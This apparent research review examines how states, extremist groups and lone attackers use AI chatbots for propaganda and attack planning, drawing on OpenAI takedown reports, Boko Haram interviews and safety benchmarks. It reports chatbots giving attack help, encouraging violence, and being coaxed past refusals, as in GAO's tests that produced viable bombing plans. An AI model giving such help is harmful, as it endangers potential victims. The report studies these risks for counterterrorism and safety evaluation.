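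The articles covered guns and crime more than before, even after accounting for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Wack and colleagues also report that topic diversity, measured by entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is the average entropy of individual articles, so the increase shows that a typical article mixed more topics. It doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever set they saw. So the operators more than doubled their output without any clear loss of quality. Wack and colleagues can't rule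 out that something else at the site changed in the same week.

DC Weekly's carefully constructed false stories spread further than its mass-produced articles. The site published more than a dozen of these stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The thousands of ordinary articles mainly made the site look real.

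Propagandists also produced a lot before they had AI. At its height, the Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. But Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between the campaign and changes in Twitter users' attitudes.

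### Campaigns that OpenAI has exposed

Much of the other evidence on states comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts it connects to influence operations and then describes what the accounts did. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These recruits seem to have written much of its research, rather than AI, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

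In one of these reports, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI had not previously seen an operation reach so far. The trick is much older than AI, though, and the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

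The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, into about a dozen outlets. Their mass-generated social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have found it much harder to write articles that real outlets would publish. AI may have saved the operators time and also, by improving their English, given them access to those outlets' readers.

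A batch of posts in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much a post's reach depends on the account's audience. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six accounts on X each published one of them. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

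Two other campaigns had little success on social media. One used fake news pages on Facebook to defend an alleged cult leader on trial in Argentina. The other promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts that praised Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of other people's work.

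| Campaign | Output | Audience | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI | Tens of thousands repeated one false story | Articles as persuasive as before, in a survey |
| Rybar | Posts in several languages | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | None reported |
| Alleged cult leader | Short articles and comments | A few hundred followers per page; some regional news sites | None reported |
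| Burke Institute | Posts and replies on five platforms | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | None reported |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | None reported |
| Russians in Latin America | Fake documents and audio scripts | Wide enough to draw official denials | A politician's public response |

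OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a message that stays within one community, to 6, for one that leads to a policy response or violence. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of five early cases scored above 2. The campaigns OpenAI described in February and August 2026 scored 3 or 4. Those that scored 4 had placed articles in mainstream news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation had already done this in Latin America. The scale measures how far a message travels, not how many people believe it. The Argentinian campaign scored a low 4 because a few regional news sites carried its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

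Follower counts can be misleading too. OpenAI describes a China-linked account with 17,000 followers that had not posted for nearly ten years, which suggests someone took it over from its original owner.

OpenAI can report only on people caught using its products, and it has a commercial reason to present AI's role as minor. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly use several companies' models. Others use open-weight models, which no company can monitor. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined French-language articles from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and concluded that models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family had most likely written them.

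The largest operation in these reports involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and when it refused, the operators apparently went ahead without it. According to the user's own status reports, the operators also forged documents and impersonated US officials to intimidate critics of the Chinese government. Such intimidation harms people even if it changes nobody's mind. The size of the staff suggests that AI had replaced only part of the work.

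### Extremist groups

Extremist groups usually have far less money than states, and AI can do some of the work of a media team. Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, has reportedly trained its propagandists in AI since 2023. CSIS describes fake news bulletins the group made after the attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, in March 2024. After an attack in the Afghan city of Bamiyan that May, a synthetic presenter read the news. Using a synthetic presenter means nobody has to risk being recognised and arrested.

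Translation may be more useful. A group that wanted to reach several countries once needed a translator for each language, but a model can now do most of that work. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, say terrorists already use models to translate and transcribe existing material.

Groups also encourage their supporters to use AI. *Voice of Khorasan*, the Khorasan branch's English-language magazine, has promoted AI tools, and a group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on making AI images. Some supporters need little encouragement to use these tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes younger jihadist supporters who have embraced AI-generated content. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) describes Islamic State supporters who make "no-brand" propaganda with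 CapCut, a popular video editor.

Far-right users make racist memes and anti-migrant pictures with image generators. Much of this comes from individuals rather than official media outlets, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added. One person can produce a great deal, as Kilcher did on a racist message board, though he did it as an experiment and wasn't trying to build a movement.

Few of these accounts give the number of people who saw the material. Glazzard and colleagues quote a 2024 assessment that called terrorists' use of AI for such purposes "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". They also cite unpublished work by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who thinks jihadists mostly aren't using generative AI, because they have no operational need for it. His view is hard to reconcile with the news bulletins unless a few enthusiasts make most of the AI material.

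### Why more propaganda may not reach more people

People have limited time to read. Glazzard and colleagues point out that AI lets everyone publish more, including advertisers, news outlets and opponents of extremism. Suppose an extremist group writes one in every 10,000 posts in people's feeds. If it uses AI to post ten times as much while everyone else posts twice as much, its share rises to about 5 in 10,000. If everyone else also posts ten times as much, its share doesn't change. Followers of an extremist channel may read most of what it publishes, but someone who spends an hour a day there won't spend ten hours if the channel publishes ten times as much.

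Platforms also delete a lot of extremist material. Meta says nearly 40,000 people work on its safety and security, and CSIS doubts that terrorist groups have the expertise to evade such efforts. Moderation is less reassuring on small platforms with few moderators, or for hateful posts that break no rule.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines the use of AI to reword each copy of a message, which could make moderation harder. Propagandists have often posted identical text from many accounts because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Identical posts look suspicious, but reworded ones could pass for the opinions of different people.

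In some countries where terrorism is a severe threat, many people aren't online. In Chad, for example, only 13 percent of people used the internet in 2025.

Using AI can also damage a group's reputation. Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace identify two such risks. Supporters may lose respect for a group because it relies on AI ("legitimacy hazard"), and people may come to see its material, or the people behind it, as fake ("authenticity depletion"). Glazzard and colleagues find these two risks hard to tell apart. They think jihadist groups have the most to lose, because their followers value religious authority and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God.

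If so, a synthetic newsreader should harm the group using it less than a synthetic preacher would. Far-right meme-makers probably have less to fear, since people don't expect memes to have religious authority. The young supporters who make "slop jihad" don't seem to mind either, so this limit may weaken as they replace older propagandists.

### How much does cheaper propaganda matter?

Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI mostly helps a group produce propaganda faster and at lower cost, but there is little evidence that this helps it recruit or radicalize many more people. They compare fears about AI with the "magic bullet" theory, which held that media messages act directly on a passive audience. Researchers have largely abandoned that theory because people ignore much of what they see and judge the rest by what they and their friends already believe.

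CSIS thinks propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI. This does not contradict Glazzard and colleagues, because CSIS is comparing uses of AI, whereas they are asking how much AI changes terrorism. Propaganda could be the most important use and still change little. CSIS itself says that most propaganda fails, and it expects AI's effects to be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

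The evidence on persuasion supports Glazzard and colleagues. DC Weekly's output more than doubled, but its articles didn't become more persuasive. CSIS also expects groups to benefit from tailoring propaganda to each person's psychology, although personalization added very little in the largest persuasion experiments.

CSIS has a stronger argument about crises, when speed matters most. A fake video released within hours of an attack could provoke a riot or a revenge attack, but the same video might have no effect if released two days later.

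Efficiency also matters more to people with few resources. A state with hundreds of propagandists can manage without AI, but a lone supporter with no language or video editing skills might produce nothing without it. AI could therefore increase the number of propagandists as well as the amount each one makes, though they would still need an audience.

Glazzard and colleagues also note that terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but prefer cheap and familiar methods for attacks. If that continues, AI will probably become common in their propaganda sooner than in their attack planning, though that wouldn't make propaganda the more harmful use.

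### Could automated accounts find their own audience?

A network of automated accounts might be able to gain real followers over several months. Each account could have its own personality, join discussions, answer objections and agree with the others. Researchers call such a network an AI swarm.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on good home computers could stay in character. Four models played eight characters with political views from far left to far right. Each character replied to 180 Reddit discussions, once to the original post and once to a comment that had changed the poster's mind:

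8 characters × 180 discussions × 2 replies × 4 models = 11,520 replies

None of the models refused. Their replies typically scored a little over 4 out of 5 for matching the character's style, tone and politics, and the scores varied more by character than by model. The far-left and far-right characters also became more extreme when they answered a counterargument. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of their replies to the original posts counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 percent of their replies to the comments.

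So a small group could automate much of the writing without relying on an AI company. However, all the scoring was done by a version of one of the four language models that wrote the replies. Olejnik didn't measure whether the replies would persuade anyone, and an account that becomes more extreme whenever someone disagrees might put people off. The test also covered single replies, not months-long relationships. Research on whole swarms is at an earlier stage. Olejnik describes a paper on them by Schroeder and colleagues as a conceptual model of the risk, without measurements.

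Real influence operators have automated parts of their work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage interactions there. They also posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

The Rybar posts give a rough idea of how large a swarm would have to be. If every account did as well as the least popular one, matching the most popular post would take:

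150,000 / 57 ≈ 2,600 accounts

A swarm could run that many accounts with far fewer people than the Chinese operation employed, which would be a big change for a small group. But each account would still need hundreds of followers. Fake accounts can follow one another, but that adds no real readers. A platform that discovers the network can also remove all of it at once, and Olejnik suggests the characters' unusual consistency could give them away.

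Accounts don't need followers if they comment where people are already talking. The Argentinian campaign commented under *Rolling Stone* posts and the Burke Institute commented on Substack, but neither campaign attracted much attention on social media. A character that keeps a conversation going might do better, but only with people who want to talk. Few people accepted Chen and colleagues' invitation to talk to a political chatbot.

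The need for distribution limits propaganda much less in small communities. A few dozen automated accounts could outnumber the real members of a fifty-person extremist forum without any followers elsewhere. Because members already read what others post there, this could be a better use of AI for a violent movement than another million posts in public feeds. It isn't known whether it would push anyone to act.

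## What practical help have attackers got from chatbots?

Practical help from chatbots is harder to study than propaganda, which is meant to be seen. The evidence is in private conversations or in camps that outsiders can't visit, so until recently most of it came from a handful of criminal cases. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published the accounts of people who had been inside an armed group while it used chatbots.

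### Inside Boko Haram

Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, is about Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and JAS, which does not. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, most of whom had left by the end of 2024.

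Former members said that both factions had set up units to work with AI. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had between five and 20 people. The units put commanders' questions to chatbots, turned the answers into advice, managed the group's accounts and subscriptions, and trained others. They used most of the well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally weren't allowed to use the chatbots and had to pass their questions up the ranks.

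Some of the expertise came from abroad. Former ISWAP members said foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching selected commanders how to use the models. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Former JAS members said their faction had received similar training through other jihadist contacts.

In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast discussion, Juelich says that fighters who captured unfamiliar equipment used to wait for advice from the Islamic State or for a trainer to arrive. A chatbot could tell them straight away what it was and how to maintain it. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that 20 well-coordinated men were sometimes enough. The members also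 described using chatbots to troubleshoot weapons, make explosives more powerful, sort out logistics and work out afterwards why an attack had failed.

Drones are probably the most serious example. ISWAP had long been trying to arm them, using the internet and foreign advisers, and members told Juelich that specific answers from AI finally enabled them to do it. Other armed groups already had armed drones, but Juelich thinks the right comparison is with what ISWAP could do before, since a weapon that others already have can still make one group more dangerous.

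### When the help went wrong

The former members also said that the chatbots sometimes invented information, and that users learned to check the answers against what they already knew. They said some people died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich couldn't tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly.

The story that news outlets repeated most often is about ISWAP fighters who asked AI how to perform a motorcycle stunt they had seen in a film, so they could get past the defences around military bases. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member says that after repeated practice it worked in the next attack. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that eighteen fighters died in training and eight succeeded. If nobody else tried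 it, more than two-thirds of the trainees died. Boko Haram may have been willing to accept those losses, but few lone attackers could learn anything this way. Another former member told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but this is hard to reconcile with eighteen deaths in practice.

Chatbots also refused some of the group's requests. Former members called this manageable and said people with enough training usually got an answer eventually. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, but the interviews can't show whether they have.

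### How reliable are the interviews?

News reports give conflicting dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them mostly in 2023 and 2024, the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) says the latest was in mid-2025. Some reports have probably confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees described. That period matters more, and Juelich says it runs from 2023 to early or mid-2025. According to eNCA, only one interviewee could describe anything as late as 2025, so nearly all the evidence is about models that are now at least two years old.

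People were therefore recalling events from months or years earlier. Someone who remembers that a bomb became more powerful after the group started using AI may credit the AI, even though a foreign trainer arrived the same month with a laptop and years of experience. Juelich acknowledges that a group's gains are hard to attribute to AI because so much else was changing.

Former members also have reasons to distort their accounts. A specialist from an AI unit might exaggerate its importance. Someone worried about prosecution might prefer to say that a machine or a foreigner supplied the idea. Others may have told a researcher who had come a long way to ask about AI what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

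On the other hand, Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost ten years and interviewed most people more than once, which makes a story harder to invent. The accounts also include deaths in training, which aren't very flattering to the group. The best reason to believe the outline is that members of two enemy factions described similar units and training, although this gives less support to any particular claim about a stronger bomb or a better attack.

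Nobody outside the study has checked those claims. AI companies could search their records for matching conversations, but OpenAI and Anthropic described their rules and safeguards to the Washington Examiner and neither confirmed nor denied specific uses. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews support what his own work had begun to find. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, thinks the interviews are imperfect on their own but could be very valuable alongside classified reports and company data.

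The study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities. According to HSToday's summary, it doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that couldn't have happened without it. ASIS International quotes a passage about complex drone attacks that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", but this refers to several improvements working together and doesn't establish that the group would have failed without a chatbot. It is fairly safe to conclude that Boko Haram used AI a lot and found it useful, but how many more people it killed as a result is unknown.

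### Plots in Europe and North America

In Europe and North America, the evidence comes mostly from the police and the courts and concerns individuals or small cells. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, collected such cases in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026. The report counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support.

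ICCT gives the figures "at least eleven" and twelve a few lines apart without reconciling them. Both could be correct, because "at least eleven" is a minimum for a fixed period, while the twelve are the cases chosen for analysis, and one of those could be older or less clearly extremist. Eleven is the safer figure for how often such cases occur.

The researchers left out people who used AI only for propaganda, so their count is a reasonable proxy for cases involving operational instructions. Little is known about some of these cases. In the newest, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 who was suspected of planning a school attack for an extremist cause. They said he had allegedly used AI in the potential planning, but they haven't said what he asked or what answers he got.

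Broekaert and Webber built a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025 whose planning involved AI. They sort the uses into three kinds. Some plotters used AI to learn, for example about avoiding detection. Some used it to visualise, for example by making pictures of the attack they had in mind. Others refined their tactics in conversation with a chatbot. This use differs most from a web search, because the chatbot can respond to a plotter's particular problem.

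Broekaert and Webber's database and ICCT's list cover overlapping periods and very likely share cases, so adding their totals would count some plots twice. ICCT's cases fit the surge that Broekaert and Webber reported for 2025, but a steep rise from almost nothing can still leave few cases.

### Did AI change the outcome?

For any one case, it helps to ask whether the person would have attacked anyway, whether the chatbot's help was correct, and whether the plot succeeded. There is rarely enough public information to answer all three questions.

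| Case | Reported help | What happened | Was the help correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Planning | An explosion, in which the man died by suicide | Not established |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Preparation, and a manifesto | A 16-year-old stabbed people at a school | Not established |
| New York, June 2025 | Making a device, by the suspect's own account | He threw it onto subway tracks; police arrested him | Not established |
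| Delhi, November 2025 | Research | A deadly explosion | Not established |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Planning, according to police | Police arrested the suspect beforehand | Not public |

The man in Las Vegas was a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier, as HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* notes. He presumably knew more about weapons than most chatbot users and had other ways to learn what he didn't know. Wells looked at this case and those in Pirkkala and New York, and found no sign that AI had provided anything difficult to get elsewhere. He also doubted that at least two of the three counted as terrorism.

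The Pirkkala attacker used a knife, so he needed little technical advice. Perhaps the conversations made him more confident or stopped him from putting the attack off. If so, the chatbot's main contribution was encouragement, as in Jaswant Singh Chail's case, and better safeguards on technical advice would not have addressed the problem.

The evidence in the New York case is the suspect's claim that he "used AI". People who have just been arrested aren't reliable witnesses to what made their crime possible, and it's unclear from his claim how much of the work the AI did.

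The Delhi attack is the most serious of the five cases because people other than the attackers died. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research explosives beforehand. This doesn't show that the cell relied on what it read there, since a group with several members and links to a wider movement usually has other sources and may have used them too.

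GNET lists further cases from 2025 and 2026, including the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs and a knife attack in Tira. It uses them to argue that a chatbot can shape someone's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing the conversation. Researchers are therefore citing some of the same attacks as evidence both that chatbots give practical help and that they influence motives. Both can happen in the same conversation, so researchers can't separate the two dangers just by listing cases.

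Chat records could settle much of this, because they would show whether a person had decided on violence before opening the chatbot and would let a specialist judge whether its answers were right. HSToday points out that companies hold these records on their servers, and that counterterrorism authorities have no established legal way to obtain them. In practice, the public hears about a few lines a prosecutor has chosen to quote, usually the most alarming ones.

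Databases of AI-assisted plots also count cases where AI made an attack less likely to succeed together with cases where it helped. For example, a chatbot's bad advice may cause a device to fail, or an alarming conversation may lead to an arrest. People who give up because a chatbot refused to help, or talked them out of it, don't appear in any database.

### Attacks without an ideological cause

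People also consult chatbots before violence unrelated to extremism. The best-known example is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content the year before but had not told the police. The case changed the debate about whether companies should have to report dangerous users.

The attacker's banned ChatGPT account is weaker evidence that chatbots have given attackers practical help. The ban shows that the company had noticed something worrying, but not that ChatGPT gave practical help with the shooting. The case also shouldn't be counted as an extremist attack unless investigators establish that the attacker was acting for an ideological cause.

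Including mass killings that serve no cause would make operational help look worse without telling us anything about extremism. This comparison sets practical help against extremist propaganda, which has little to do with such killings. It makes sense to count both ideological and non-ideological killings when judging how dangerous a chatbot is, since one that helps one kind of killer will help the other. Some attackers are hard to place, particularly young people who mix fragments of several ideologies with a fascination with violence itself, so any total will depend on a few judgement calls.

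### Was the earlier view wrong?

Until mid-2026, most researchers thought that terrorists made little operational use of AI. Ahram Online's *AI-powered terrorism* reports that in November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism had found little evidence of systematic use and judged that extremists were still experimenting. ADF Magazine (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, as saying in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI to speed up what they already did. That same month Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, knew of only one case in which someone had discussed an attack plan with a chatbot, the Chail case, according to LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used*. Hall thought the absence of attacks might mean that people were exaggerating the issue.

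Wells reached a similar conclusion that September. One explanation he suggested was that groups in the countries worst affected by terrorism had no reason to change because they were doing well enough without AI. But if Juelich's interviewees are right, Islamic State trainers in one of those countries had by then spent about two years teaching Boko Haram commanders to use chatbots.

Researchers missed this, probably because they could collect propaganda from public channels but couldn't see into a camp in north-eastern Nigeria. Jihadist supporters were also arguing online about whether Islam permits the use of AI at all, which made the movement look hesitant. Juelich thinks that this led people to pay too much attention to AI propaganda, and that armed groups have good reasons to hide what they do with AI.

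The study overturns the claim that jihadist groups barely used AI for operations, at least for Boko Haram, and counts against Thomas Hegghammer's view that jihadists had no operational need for it. Computer Weekly reports that Hall had expected any gains to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, but on this evidence the reverse may be true. An organised group can hire specialists, pay for several subscriptions and keep going after losing fighters in training, while a lone attacker has nobody else to notice that an answer is wrong.

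But the more cautious part of the earlier view still holds. Hadley and Hall both expected small improvements to existing methods, which is mostly what the former members described. Tricia Bacon of American University, who took part in the discussion with Byman and colleagues, made an informed guess that the gains were 5 or 10 percent in some activities of some groups, and perhaps 20 percent at most. European security services also describe a persistent terrorist threat that has not fundamentally changed, according to *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, though most of those reports date from 2025.

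It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other groups. Juelich argues that the Islamic State spreads technical skills through its whole network, so other branches have probably had similar training. Al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia, seems to be behind. Bacon, who had recently visited Mogadishu, thinks this is partly because its members limit their use of phones and the internet for fear of American air strikes, and partly because the group is busy learning to use drones. The Somali government has benefited more from AI so far, through cameras that track vehicles in the capital.

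### Is practical help still rare?

There are few known cases involving individual attackers. Eleven plots between January 2025 and late October 2026 is about six a year. Even if all of them had been in the EU, that rate would be only about 13 percent of the 45 attacks Europol counted for 2025, and many were presumably in North America. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. Eleven is also tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

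The true number of plots involving chatbots is almost certainly higher, because investigators don't always look for the conversations and courts don't always release them. If the count rises as Wells expects, AI use could become common among attackers but still rarely help them, because most might learn nothing they couldn't have found in an afternoon of searching.

Boko Haram used AI routinely for practical help. Members described asking it whenever they didn't understand something, and a unit of up to 20 people existed to do the asking. Such help is still rare when measured by number of groups, since Boko Haram is the only one with such detailed published evidence, but it may not be when measured by potential deaths. ASIS International puts the death toll of the conflict at about 43,000 since the movement emerged in the early 2000s, or very roughly 2,000 a year. If AI raised that by 10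 percent, 200 more people would die each year, compared with six deaths from terrorism in the whole of the EU in 2025. Bacon's percentages were about how well groups do certain tasks, and there is no reason to expect deaths to rise in proportion. Still, a modest improvement in one large armed group's abilities could easily do more harm than all the known plots by individuals in Europe and North America.

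## How much does AI add to what an attacker could already do?

Former members of Boko Haram could describe what chatbots did for them, but nobody knows how the group would have managed without AI. Researchers can study AI's contribution more directly by giving people or chatbots some of the tasks an attacker faces. The results range from large gains to none, mostly because the studies measure different things.

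### Four ways to measure uplift

Researchers can most easily measure whether a model answers or refuses a dangerous request. They can send thousands of requests and repeat the test whenever a company releases a new model. But an answer may be wrong, or contain only what a quick web search would find, so this method is better for measuring a company's safeguards than for measuring how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities.

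Having experts judge the answers is better because they can rule out the useless ones, but they still have to guess what an attacker would do with an answer. An expert reading a vague instruction can unknowingly fill in a missing step that would leave a beginner stuck.

A randomized trial can measure how much AI helps, which otherwise has to be guessed. Researchers give some people AI and a search engine, give others only the search engine, and compare how many in each group succeed at the same task. Such trials are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, as *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, points out. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a bomb, so they use written plans or harmless laboratory work instead.

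The strongest evidence would be a rise in the number or deadliness of real attacks that only AI could explain, but attacks are too rare to reveal one. The EU's total for 2025 was 45. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of that size up or down by about seven, its square root, so a 10 percent rise due to AI, only four or five attacks, would be too small to detect.

Tech Against Terrorism has collected more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. Some of these attacks may have had no ideological cause. The death toll also doesn't show how many victims would have survived if the attackers had used only a search engine.

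### Do chatbots answer?

Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as users interested in committing violence, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half of the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76 percent of responses.

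Some of this help was easy to find elsewhere. ChatGPT, for instance, gave campus maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence. Most of these chatbots missed or ignored warning signs, but the results don't show how much more an attacker could do with their help. More unusually, Character.AI, which offers chatbots with different personalities, actively encouraged violence in seven cases, which a search engine wouldn't do.

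The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026, comes closer to measuring uplift because it tests whether an answer goes beyond what is easy to find on the web. The organisation sent almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses and gave usable help in about a third. In 15 percent, they began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway.

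The one-third figure is a share of responses, although some accounts describe it as a share of models. The introduction to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) says about a third of chatbots might help, but the article itself gives the figure as 32 percent of queries. The models differed widely. Claude and Falcon3 were the safest, while two open-weight models without their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

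Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative minimum, because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions. But the models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives and only about a third of those about knives, so some of the usable answers may have given help an attacker hardly needs.

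In October 2026 the organisation released results for more than 130 models. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. This is a very strict standard. Suppose a test includes 300 requests about mass-casualty subjects, and a model answers an average of one such request in 200. Its chance of failing is:

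1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78 percent

The strictness is reasonable because an attacker may need only one good answer. But the October figure counts models and the July figure counts responses, so comparing them doesn't show that models became less safe over the summer.

The October results also show how much a model's safety depends on its safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 with them and about 3 without them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*.

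### Four plans in under 12 hours

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried to get whole attack plans from chatbots instead of single answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the previous spring. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each chatbot a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid to plan, and ran one test with each.

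Each of the four chatbots produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards each time.

One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to suggestions of something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). So the safeguards may have worked most of the time but still failed against someone who kept trying. All four companies say they have improved their products since the test. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models, and a single test of each would be a poor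 basis for ranking them.

GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned scattered information into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO ran only four tests, all with chatbots, and had nobody attempt the same task with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A real attacker also couldn't ask a bomb squad commander which parts of the plan were right.

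### What is a saved month worth?

If GAO is right, chatbots mostly save attackers time. This matters even though many attackers have plenty of time, because the longer someone spends preparing, the more chances there are for them to change their mind or for somebody to notice. In the prison records that Schumann and colleagues studied, the authorities had stopped most would-be attackers beforehand.

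A chatbot can help more people reach the point of attacking just by saving them time, even if it provides only information they could have found themselves. Suppose 100 people each need ten weeks to prepare an attack, and every week 5 percent of those still involved give up or get caught. About 60 will reach the day of the attack (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a chatbot saves each of them six weeks, about 81 will (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), an increase of more than a third.

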